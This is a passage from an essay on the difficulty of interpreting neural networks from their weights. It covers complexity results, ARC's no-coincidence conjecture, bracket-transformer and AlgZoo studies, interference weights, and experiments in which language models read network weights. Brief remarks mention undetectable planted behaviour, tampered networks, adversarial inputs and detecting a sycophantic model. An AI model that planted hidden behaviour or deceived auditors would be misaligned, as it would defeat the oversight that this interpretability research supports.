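The last clause requires $x_2$ to be false. The first clause then requires $x_1$ to be true, and the second requires it to be false. No choice works, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

To turn a formula into a ReLU network, we write 1 for true and 0 for false. The parts of a clause, such as $x_1$ or "not $x_1$", are its literals, and "not $x_1$" has the value $1 - x_1$. For each clause we compute

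$$c = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - \text{sum of its literals})$$

If all the literals are false, the sum is 0 and so is $c$. If at least one is true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU is off, and $c$ is 1. With $m$ clauses, the output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(c_1 + \dots + c_m - (m-1)\bigr)$$

This is 1 if all the clauses hold. If any clause fails, the sum is at most $m - 1$ and the output is 0. The three clauses above give

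$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr)$$

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | First inner ReLU | Second | Third | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output $y$ is always 0. If we delete the last clause, the formula becomes satisfiable and $y$ is 1 whenever $x_2$ is 1. In general, the network outputs 0 on every input of 0s and 1s exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. It has only one unit for each clause and one for the output.

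The restriction to 0s and 1s matters. At (0.5, 0.5), the example network outputs 0.5. If inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, we can repair the construction by subtracting one more term for each input, inside the outer ReLU:

$$x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$$

This is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearest whole number, so it adds nothing when $x_i$ is 0 or 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding every input to the nearest whole number gives a point where some clause fails, and that clause's inner ReLU is 1 there. Going back to the original input lowers that ReLU by at most the total distance moved, and the new terms subtract exactly that distance. The total inside the outer ReLU therefore can't rise above 0.

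### What the hardness results say

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. The question "Is this network zero on every input of 0s and 1s?" is in coNP, because a single input with a nonzero output proves that the answer is no. The translation from formulas shows that the question is coNP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every problem in NP and coNP.

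Ordinary logic circuits present the same kind of difficulty. Deciding whether two of them are equivalent is coNP-complete, a result Jordan calls well known in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-hard.

The result limits proofs as well as running time. If every network that always outputs 0 had a short proof of this, meaning one of length at most polynomial in the size of the network, in some proof system that a computer could check quickly, then NP would equal coNP. Most complexity theorists think the two differ. If they are right, every such proof system lacks short proofs for some of these networks.

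Mechanistic interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied how hard such searches are in their 2025 paper, *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. A strict version of the search is to find the smallest set of units that gives the right output on every input. In the satisfiability network, that set is empty if the formula is unsatisfiable and has at least one unit otherwise, so anyone who could always find the smallest circuit could solve the satisfiability problem. This argument doesn't cover the circuits that researchers usually accept in practice, which only have to work well on average over a dataset.

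Cryptographic results also imply, under standard assumptions, that someone could plant behaviour in a network that no efficient method would detect.

### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

All these results are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no fast method works on every network, but one might still work on every network that anyone has trained. Solvers often handle large practical problems that are hard in theory, and the best verifier solved 94% of the problems in the 2026 competition. Training also seems unlikely to produce anything like the puzzle network, because it improves a network in small steps, and a nearly correct version of MD5 is no more useful than a completely wrong one.

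This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that trained networks are easy to read. Training can make a network memorise data that has no pattern, and researchers still can't fully explain some small trained networks. An auditor who suspects tampering also can't assume that a network is typical, because whoever tampered with it may have chosen one that is hard to read.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts that adversarial obfuscation could make it hopeless to analyse a network's finished weights. It proposes watching the training process instead and recording each new piece of structure as it appears. This might help a company that trains its own models, but an outsider who receives only the finished weights could not do it.

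To get beyond worst cases, we could ask whether unusual behaviour generally leaves some sign in a network's structure.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, we would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even if they couldn't prove it. The Alignment Research Center turned this idea into a precise conjecture in 2023 and later published it in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

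ARC's first attempt was about logic circuits that output 1 on every input, a case close to constant networks. It had two flaws. Many natural kinds of deep random circuit are nearly always constant, so there is no coincidence to explain. Also, a checker could run the circuit on a few inputs without looking at its structure.

The final version uses reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. A circuit has property $P$ if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

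For a random circuit, this would be an astonishing coincidence. With $n = 20$, about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. The chance of none is

$$\left(1 - 2^{-20}\right)^{2^{40}} \approx e^{-2^{20}} \approx 10^{-455{,}000}$$

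There are at most about 10<sup>70,000</sup> circuits of the size that ARC suggests, so we wouldn't expect even one of them to have property $P$ by chance. Some circuits do have it, though. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it for an obvious reason, since it turns final zeros into ones.

The conjecture says that there is always a reason of some kind, and that we can write it down. More exactly, there is a fast checking program that receives a circuit and a piece of advice about it, such that

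- for every circuit with property $P$, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice can fall short of a proof. Consider a circuit that leaves the first 20 of its 60 bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 40. About a million combinations of those 40 bits end in 20 zeros, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect one such output on average, with a 37% chance of none. The advice "It ignores the first 20 bits" therefore makes property $P$ unsurprising. The program has to accept this advice for the 37% of such circuits that have the property, and may also accept it for the 63% that don't.

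This tolerance for mistakes is essential. If we replaced 99% with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers don't believe. To show this, ARC takes any logic circuit $C$ and builds a reversible circuit that receives three blocks of bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. It returns them unchanged if $C(x) = 1$ and flips every bit of $z$ if $C(x) = 0$. If some $x$ makes $C$ output 1, then a $z$ of all zeros comes back unchanged and property $P$ fails. If no such $x$ exists, the circuit always flips $z$ and has the property. (The post's footnote says that the property holds when $C$ is satisfiable, but its construction gives the reverse.)

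### What would follow if the conjecture were true?

The Alignment Forum version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* says ARC's belief in its whole research programme rests at least partly on the conjecture. ARC wants to explain why a trained network performs so much better than a random one, and to use the explanation to estimate the risk of rare failures. If the conjecture were false, ARC's researchers might stop believing such explanations exist, and might change direction.

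Even if the conjecture is true, that would not make networks readable. It would guarantee that advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. The advice could also be longer than the circuit, since its length only has to be polynomial, although ARC suspects that it could be about as long. ARC doesn't expect people to understand its explanations, which are meant for computer programs that estimate risks. When a commenter asked whether a compressed lookup table would count as an explanation, a reply on *A computational no-coincidence principle* said that an explanation would have to include learned facts, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". An explanation of a large language model would therefore have to include a very long list of facts.

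Random reversible circuits also differ from trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to narrow this gap by finding random neural networks that behave like random functions. They tracked the correlation between the pre-activations for two different inputs through the layers of a very wide network. With ReLU, according to their formula, a correlation of 0 rises to 0.32 after one more layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and eventually approaches 1. A random ReLU network therefore treats different inputs more and more alike as it gets deeper.

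With tanh, the correlation shrinks towards 0 instead. Dunbar and Aaronson show that this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average output is zero for inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution. ReLU would meet this condition if we subtracted about 0.4 from its output. Their result depends on an approximation for wide networks, and for most activation functions the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth.

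They then state a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each −1 or 1, and $n$ outputs. The property that is supposed to be rare is that no input makes all the outputs negative. As written, though, it doesn't seem to be rare. There are $2^n$ inputs, and each has a $2^{-n}$ chance of making all $n$ outputs negative, so we would expect one such input on average. If the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks have the property, and a program that accepts all of these can't reject 99% of networks. The property would be rare if it instead required that no input make half of the outputs negative.

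Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their version is true. They say that if the original conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That seems a little too strong, since a single family of unexplained circuits would refute the conjecture even if such circuits were extremely rare.

### Reasons to doubt the conjecture

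An ARC researcher acknowledges in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle* that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter appeals to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that we often can't predict what a simple system will do except by running it. On this view, most true statements about such systems have no explanation shorter than checking them. For instance, a simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason.

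ARC answers that this coincidence isn't big enough to need an explanation. If each of 1,000 programs has a 1% chance of doing something odd, about ten of them will, and those ten don't need explaining. The conjecture is only about properties so improbable that we wouldn't expect a single example among all the circuits of a given size. I find this answer persuasive against the example of the program that stops, but it doesn't show that every circuit with property $P$ has an explanation we can write down.

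*refuting NCP*, an informal note, predicts that the principle holds for many "squishy" systems, roughly those we can compress, but not in general. If trained networks are among the systems where it holds, ARC's approach could still work on them even if the conjecture is false.

The experimental evidence is limited. ARC's researchers generated small reversible circuits with property $P$ and found it immediately obvious why each one had it. But we can expect small circuits to have simple structures, and the conjecture is about growing circuits.

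The question would be hard to settle by proof. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that disproving the conjecture would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. The post also shows that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself. In that version, the share of circuits without property $P$ that the program wrongly accepts can be made as small as we like, though checking may take much longer as that share shrinks. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

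A counterexample would also be hard to present. If someone described an infinite family of circuits and proved that all of them have property $P$, a checking program could accept that proof as advice, so the family would no longer be a counterexample. A commenter raised this problem, and ARC replied that someone could still prove that every checking program fails on some circuit, without saying which one.

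*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC's researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. It says good toy examples would be a major step forward, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

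## Do ordinarily trained networks look more complicated than they are?

Jane Street designed its puzzle to be hard. Nobody makes an ordinary network hard to read on purpose, but training doesn't favour readable weights either. It only reduces the network's error, and messy weights can have the same error as tidy ones.

To tell whether a trained network is simpler than it looks, we need some idea of what a simple solution would look like. Researchers therefore tend to train small networks on tasks with a known simple solution, then search the weights for that solution or another simple one.

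### Matching brackets

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that read the start of a sequence of brackets and predict the next bracket. "Myopic" is the paper's word for methods that examine one part of a network at a time. The sequences use several types of bracket, which have to close in the right order, so [()] is valid and ([)] is not. After "[()", the next bracket could be "]" or a new opening bracket, but not ")". To predict this correctly, the network needs the type of the most recent bracket that is still open.

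A programmer would solve this with a stack, putting each opening bracket on top and removing it when its closing bracket appears. In the corresponding attention pattern, every position attends to the last bracket still open. Earlier research had found patterns like this in trained transformers.

Wen and colleagues asked which attention patterns can work. They studied two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket, where depth is the number of brackets open at that point. The second layer multiplies a vector for each bracket so far by that bracket's attention weight, adds up the results, and rescales the total to a fixed length.

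Suppose the total for some sequence is $v$, and inserting a matched pair such as adds $s$ to it. If we insert $\beta$ copies of the pair, the rescaled total is

$$\frac{v + \beta s}{\|v + \beta s\|} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\|s\|} \quad \text{as } \beta \to \infty$$

The limit doesn't depend on $v$, but only $v$ contains the type of the bracket that is still open. A network will therefore go wrong on long enough sequences unless $s = 0$, which means the two brackets of a matched pair have to cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It makes sense intuitively, because a closed pair shouldn't affect what comes next. They also proved an approximate version for networks that are nearly optimal on sequences of limited length.

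The condition leaves attention very free. Write $\alpha$ for the attention weight of each bracket in a pair and $u$ for its vector:

$$\alpha_{\text{open}}\,u_{\text{open}} + \alpha_{\text{close}}\,u_{\text{close}} = 0$$

If the opening bracket has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of (3, 0), the closing bracket could have a weight of 0.3 and a vector of (−1, 0). Equal weights also work, with vectors of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The ratio of the two weights must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair, but the attention pattern can otherwise be nearly random, because the vectors can offset differences between the weights.

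Attention can even be uniform, with the same weight on every position. For "[()", the total is then proportional to $a + b - b = a$, where $a$ belongs to "[" and $b$ to "(". The later layers can recognise $a$ and predict "]". Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer with uniform attention can handle sequences of any length, as long as each begins with a special marker. Without the marker, "[(" and "[([(" would have the same average. The transformers they trained with attention fixed to be uniform were over 99% accurate.

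That network adds and subtracts vectors, which is at least as simple as using a stack. But the explanation isn't in its attention pattern, so someone who looked there expecting a stack would find nothing and might conclude that the network is hard to understand.

### What the trained transformers looked like

These proofs show which solutions are possible, but training might still tend to produce the stack. To check, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and nesting at most four deep. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. Most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack, and the patterns differed between networks that started from different random weights.

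The difference between two patterns is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Over 40 random starts, the average difference was 2.27, or 2.20 if the network also received each bracket's position. Two random patterns differ by 2.85 on average.

That comparison is harder to interpret than it seems, because differences can exceed 2.85. Random patterns spread attention thinly, which makes them fairly similar, whereas two networks that put all their attention on different positions differ by 2 in every row of the pattern. In further tests with three-layer transformers and sequences of 19 brackets, the average difference was at most 0.23 in the first layer, 5 to 8 in the second and about 24 to 26 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. Attention in the first layer was nearly uniform in every run, and the last layers had very little in common.

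Some of this mess was in the function the transformers computed, not only in how they computed it. They did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned the rule itself. Those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse, although this correlation disappeared in a repeat of the experiment with incomplete sequences. Penalising a network for changing its predictions when matched brackets preceded the input made it satisfy the balance condition more closely and improved its accuracy on long sequences. The original networks therefore computed something close to the simple function on short sequences but something messier on long ones, which an exact description would have to include.

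An attention pattern can also look meaningful when it isn't. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input, and it reached over 96% accuracy. One of its layers attended only to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The connections that skip the attention layers could carry the input instead.

### Can we learn anything from one weight matrix?

Wen and colleagues also proved a theorem about single components. Given any transformer with $L$ layers and a somewhat wider one with $4L$ layers and random weights, we can, with high probability, make the second closely approximate the first just by setting some of the random weights to zero.

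This works because a random network with enough weights contains a useful combination of them for nearly any purpose. Approximating each of the $L$ original layers takes two random layers, which leaves $2L$ random layers that only have to pass their input on. These can be at any depth.

Now suppose somebody inspects one weight matrix of the large network. Whichever matrix they choose, we can arrange for it to be in an idle layer. The rest of the network could then compute either of two quite different functions without that matrix changing, so no method that looks only at that matrix could tell the two networks apart.

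The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that training would find them. It also matters less for anyone who can inspect the neighbouring layers, since they could notice that the matrix does nothing. Wen and colleagues say their results don't rule out understanding a particular model by tracing whole circuits.

### Weights that training never changed

Some weights look random because they are. The gradient of an incoming weight is proportional to its input, so if an input is 0 in every training example, its weights receive no gradient and keep their random initial values. (Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, would gradually pull them towards zero.)

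Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, describe this effect in networks that play miniature Atari games. The board is a 10 × 10 grid, with a separate copy of the grid for each kind of object, and each cell has 32 outgoing weights. In Breakout, the paddle stays in the bottom row, so the other 90 cells in the paddle's grid are always 0. The 90 × 32 = 2,880 weights from those cells stay at their small initial values, and setting them all to zero would not change any of the network's moves.

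In this case, the useless weights are easy to spot. When Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute plotted the size of each cell's weights, the paddle's row stood out, and so did the corridors of the maze in Pac-Man. Similarly, in a small language model trained on ordinary text, they found that a few rare special tokens had embeddings (the weights that turn each token into a vector) that still looked freshly initialised.

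Being within the initial range is much weaker evidence. Ahmed reports that 95.8% of the first-layer weights in one of his fast-food classifiers were still within the range from which the software draws initial weights, about −0.19 to 0.19. But a weight that moved from 0.05 to 0.15 would still be in that range. The classifier was 54.67% accurate with ten classes, far better than the 10% it would get by guessing, so training had clearly changed some of the weights usefully. The inputs were colour photographs, so there is no reason to think they were inactive. The weights stayed in the range because the network had not trained for long on its 2,400 images.

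Ahmed's other figure, 99.1%, is for a network that he stopped after three updates. His optimiser, Adam, moved each weight by at most roughly 0.001 per update, so only weights within about 0.003 of the edge of the range could leave it, and only if they moved outwards. If the initial weights were spread evenly, that would be about 0.8% of them, so we would expect a figure very close to 99.1% even if every weight had moved. To find out how many weights stayed the same, one would have to compare them with their initial values.

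Random weights can also be useful. A random first layer still passes on information about the image, and later layers can learn to use it. So a weight with no learned content may still affect the output, unlike the paddle's 2,880 weights.

Goworek and colleagues also compare trained networks with one that GPT-6 Astra wrote directly. Astra's network scored 517 at Breakout with only 815 (4%) of its 20,486 weights nonzero, whereas nearly all the weights were nonzero in a network trained by reinforcement learning. The MIT researchers who first ran the experiment report that a trained network with the same architecture as Astra's scored only 25, though they probably didn't tune its training well. Playing Breakout well evidently doesn't require many nonzero weights. However, the two networks play differently, so this doesn't show that the trained one computes something simple.

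### A network that learned to add

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a trained network that adds two 8-bit numbers with a surprisingly simple algorithm. The network takes the numbers as sixteen inputs of −1 or 1 and outputs the eight bits of their sum, ignoring overflow. It has three layers of 12, 10 and 8 units, and 422 weights.

Many first-layer units had weights that doubled from one bit to the next, such as 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with nearly the same weights for both of the numbers being added. Digital-to-analog converters use the same pattern to turn a row of bits into a single voltage. The author had expected to find logic gates that add one digit at a time and carry to the next, as in a computer chip.

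To see why this helps, take the three-bit numbers 3 (011) and 6 (110), and write the bits as 0 and 1 for simplicity. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the weighted sum is

$$(0 + 2 + 1) + (4 + 2 + 0) = 9$$

A single unit has now added the numbers without carrying, but the sum, 9, still has to be turned back into bits. As we count upwards, the last binary digit repeats every 2 numbers, the second-last every 4 and the third-last every 8, so a wave with the matching period can give each digit. For 9, the three digits are 0, 0 and 1, reading from left to right, which is correct if we ignore the overflow.

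The network's first layer uses an activation function that looks like one period of a flattened sine wave, and its units produce waves with periods such as 4, 8 and 32. The later layers combine these waves and use tanh to push the results close to −1 or 1, so the saturated units again act as switches.

This example is encouraging, but the author had to make the network easier to read. Although it had only 422 weights, the author couldn't at first work out what it was doing by looking at them. The patterns became clear only after the author repeatedly rounded weights close to values such as 0, 0.5 and 1, training the network further each time. The author had also designed the activation function for binary logic, though the network still worked with an ordinary sine in its place.

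The explanation isn't complete either. Some output bits depend on less tidy combinations of waves, and the post doesn't use the algorithm to predict how accurate the network should be. The reported test covered 32,385 pairs of numbers, about half of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs.

### How well must we understand a network?

ARC uses a stricter standard. Its *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They failed to fully understand the next largest that they studied in depth, which has 432. They cite earlier work aimed at full understanding, including work on networks that balance brackets, but they don't think the field is close to understanding theirs.

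For ARC, explaining a network means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from its structure, without relying on test runs. If a network chooses among ten positions, "10%" is already an estimate of this kind, but a very poor one. ARC judges estimates in two ways:

- Is the estimate as accurate as random sampling would be with the same amount of computation?
- How much remains surprising? If the explanation relies on a finding that had a 50% chance of being true, that counts as one bit of surprise, and a one-in-four finding counts as two. The explanation is complete if the total, plus any surprise left in the network's actual accuracy, is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training put into the weights.

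The three networks that ARC describes in detail read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest. After each number $x$, they update their hidden units $h$ with

$$h \to \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + ux)$$

The smallest has two hidden units and ten weights, and reads only two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC gives a perfect version with simple weights:

$$u = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

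After the first number $x_0$, the hidden units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$. Their difference is $x_0$, as in the zero network, so $Wh$ is $(-x_0, x_0)$. After the second number $x_1$, the units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. The output layer subtracts each unit from the other, which gives scores of $x_1 - x_0$ and $x_0 - x_1$. For the numbers 5 and 2, the scores are −3 and 3, so the network correctly picks the second position.

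The trained network has less regular weights and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers showed that the difference between its two scores is always $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that depend on which units are on. In four of the six cases, all that matters is which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2,000. This difference slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, and the error rate calculated from that tilt is 1 in 13,000.

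The explanation takes 40 bits in total, with 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, which it estimates only roughly.

| Weights | Numbers to read | Accuracy | Accuracy of ARC's handmade version | Does ARC understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Yes |
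| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | Partly |

Checking every case worked for the smallest network, but the number of cases grows exponentially with depth. An explanation that covers every case would soon contain more bits than the weights. For the 32-weight network, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

A search of the 432-weight network found a recognisable role for five of its sixteen hidden units. One tracks, one step late, the largest number so far (or 0 if every number has been negative). Others calculate what the largest number would be if one of the recent numbers were left out. This is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. The handmade network does this for all ten positions, but it needs 22 hidden units, and the trained network has only 16.

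The other eleven units mostly have many strong connections, and ARC's researchers couldn't match them to the handmade version. They also ignored small weights without calculating how much error that caused. As a result, they have no estimate of the network's accuracy that can compete with sampling. Sampling is hard to beat here because ten thousand test runs would take under 30 million multiplications and give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has asked other researchers to try to find a method that can compete with it.

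One reader has since found that four of the units roughly follow a linear formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another replaced every number except the largest two with zeros, and the network then got everything right. If that holds up, the basic algorithm may be fairly simple, and the 4.7% error rate may come from interference by the other eight numbers.

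The second reader also noticed that, once the two largest numbers have arrived, the same units tend to stay on or off, so the rest of the calculation is linear. This simplifies the calculation, but the linear map is different for each of the 90 possible arrangements of the two numbers, and a list of 90 maps is not obviously simpler than 432 weights. Both readers relied on observed activations, while ARC wants the same facts derived from the weights. Neither has estimated the network's accuracy, so the network still lacks an explanation by ARC's standard.

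That standard is demanding, and failing to meet it doesn't show that a network has no simple description. Many people would be satisfied with "it tracks the two largest numbers and sometimes gets confused by the others", but somebody worried about rare failures would also want to know when that confusion happens.

### Degeneracy in trained networks

A more general approach is to study how degenerate the weights are. A network's weights are degenerate if we can change them in some direction without changing the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Every redundancy described earlier makes the weights degenerate, and there are other sources of degeneracy because the loss depends only on the network's outputs on the training data.

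Simpler functions tend to leave more freedom in the choice of weights. Suppose a network computes $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are its two weights. If the right answer is $x$, the loss is proportional to $(ab-1)^2$, and the best weights form a curve that includes $(1, 1)$ and $(2, \tfrac12)$. From any point on the curve, we can move only along it without increasing the loss. If the right answer is always 0, the loss is proportional to $(ab)^2$. Starting from $a = b = 0$, we can change either weight alone by any amount without affecting the loss. Changing both to 0.1 raises $(ab)^2$ to only 0.0001.

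*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that this freedom may be one reason networks are hard to reverse-engineer. It proposes describing a network in new coordinates, called the interaction basis, that leave out the degenerate directions. The hope is that the parts of the network will then have fewer connections with one another and fall into recognisable modules.

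*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) develops a version of this for practical use. The new coordinates gave sparse, modular and interpretable descriptions of toy models, but the method was much less useful on language models. One possible reason is that it assumes a network has no more features (meaningful quantities that the network represents) than coordinates to store them in.

The method may have missed degeneracy in language models, so the disappointing result doesn't show that they have little of it. Even if we could count the free directions perfectly, we would learn only how many weights we could do without, and we would still have to work out what the others compute.

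### Connections that do nothing useful

If a network has more features than coordinates, the features' directions have to overlap, and the overlaps create connections that are real but have no useful role. Researchers at Anthropic described these connections in 2025 and called them interference weights.

Suppose that two units store three features, in directions 120° apart:

$$(1,\, 0), \qquad (-0.5,\, 0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\, -0.87)$$

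A ReLU unit in the next layer is supposed to detect the first feature, so its incoming weights are (1, 0). Its connections to the three features have strengths of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the last two are interference. If only the second feature is active, the pre-activation is −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the interference doesn't affect the output. If the first two features are active together, the output is 0.5 instead of 1.

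Whether this interference matters depends on how often the features are active together. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on only 0.01%, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove the interference.

In larger networks, interference could easily outnumber the useful connections. If 10,000 features have random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, there are about 100 million connections between them, with a typical accidental strength of 0.03. About 160,000 of these would be stronger than 0.1 by chance, whether positive or negative, so a useful connection with a strength of 0.1 would be very hard to pick out by size. To tell useful connections from interference, we would also need to know which features tend to be active together, which depends on the data.

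Unlike redundancy, interference can't be removed without slightly changing the function. We can leave it out if we only want to describe what the network does on typical inputs. But an attacker could look for inputs that activate the wrong features together, and we couldn't anticipate these inputs from a description that omits interference.

### How often does the complexity disappear?

Nobody knows how often ordinarily trained networks look more complicated than they are. The examples above are a poor sample, because researchers chose tasks with simple solutions, and people who fail to explain a network are unlikely to write about it. Even so, complete explanations are scarce, and the networks that have them are tiny. Researchers more often explain a network's main behaviour but leave some of it unexplained, such as the bracket transformers' mistakes on long sequences.

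Serra and colleagues came closest to a systematic measurement. They could remove hardly any units from image classifiers trained without a penalty on the weights, which suggests that exact redundancy is uncommon unless training encourages it. But their method misses most kinds of cancellation and doesn't cover approximate simplifications, which may be much more common.

For large language models, there seems to be no published figure for the share of weights that one could remove without changing any output, and exact solvers can't handle networks of that size. There also seems to be no published figure for the share of connections that are only interference. Measuring that would require a reliable list of the model's features, which nobody has. Counting the weights that training never changed would be easier, but it requires the initial weights, which developers seldom publish.

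## Can language models tell what a network does from its weights alone?

Explaining even a small trained network can take researchers a long time, and ARC's team couldn't fully explain one with 432 weights. A language model might do some of this work faster. In weight reading, researchers give the model a network's weights as text and ask it what the network does.

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT claimed in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that language models can "natively read & write" neural network weights. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, dates the post to 2 November and lists several follow-up studies from the next ten days. The MIT researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These were the reading experiments, as Kundu summarises them:

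| What Astra read | Could it run code? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four game-playing networks | No | Named all four games |
| Three image generators with 23,824 weights each | No | Named the shape that each one draws |
| The middle layers of three small language models | Yes | Named the training language in 6 of 6 attempts and found the copying heads |
| Pairs of language models, one of them sycophantic | Yes | Picked the sycophantic one in 0 of 4 attempts |
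| The same pairs, with attention patterns for prompts that Astra wrote | Yes | Right for 3 of 3 pairs |

Copying heads are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated passage. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear. The post also describes writing and editing weights. In one example, editing 0.016% of a language model's weights raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

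"Natively" covers quite different experimental conditions here. Matthew Honnibal, a critic whom Goworek and colleagues cite, counts only three experiments that used only the raw weights. Astra could run Python in every experiment on a language model, and for the maths edit it could also run the model.

Most of the experiments were single runs, according to Oksanen. Kundu says the post reports no controls, but Goworek and colleagues describe one, in which the MIT researchers shuffled the weights.

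### Naming games from the first layer

Goworek and colleagues began a three-day replication the day after the post appeared. They showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each of the four game networks three times, and each model named the game correctly in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement, both models did no better than chance. The correct answers therefore depended on the weights, not just on the size of the network or the wording of the question.

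Results for a weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, show why this control matters. The model named the game or shape in 11 of 28 cases, but it also scored 4 out of 14 on shuffled weights. It answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight shuffled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

What Astra and Claude read may have been fairly simple. The prompt says which of the networks' 10 × 10 input grids holds the player, the moving objects, the rewards and the obstacles. The blogger Sean Goedecke showed that a few lines of code can turn the first layer into a picture. For each cell $c$, the code calculates the overall size of the 32 weights that leave it:

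$$\text{brightness}(c) = \sqrt{w_{1c}^2 + w_{2c}^2 + \dots + w_{32,c}^2}$$

Inputs that are always 0 keep their small initial weights, so the picture roughly shows where each kind of object went during training. The player's grid has a bright row for Breakout's paddle, a bright column for Pong, and a band up the middle for Freeway.

A picture like this ignores every later layer. Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra reads those layers by training networks on three games that the original study hadn't used and asking Astra about each of them three times.

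| Game | What Astra recovered | What Astra missed |
|---|---|---|
| Whac-A-Mole, where the "do nothing" action whacks | The nine holes, some of them dangerous, and the game's name in 3 of 3 runs | How the player whacks a mole |
| A falling asteroid tries to hit a spaceship that shoots at it | A goal on the bottom row, moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards |
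| A shooter stays on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | The layout, and in one run that "up" and "down" probably fire | In two runs, that the player shoots at all |

Astra was clearly getting some information from the weights. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network, with less training, used only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. It also described the asteroid game's board nearly correctly, but called the game Frogger all three times.

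Some of these misses are more understandable than others, because the weights determine which action the network chooses in each position but not what that action does in the game. A reader could describe the asteroid network perfectly without learning where the hazards come from.

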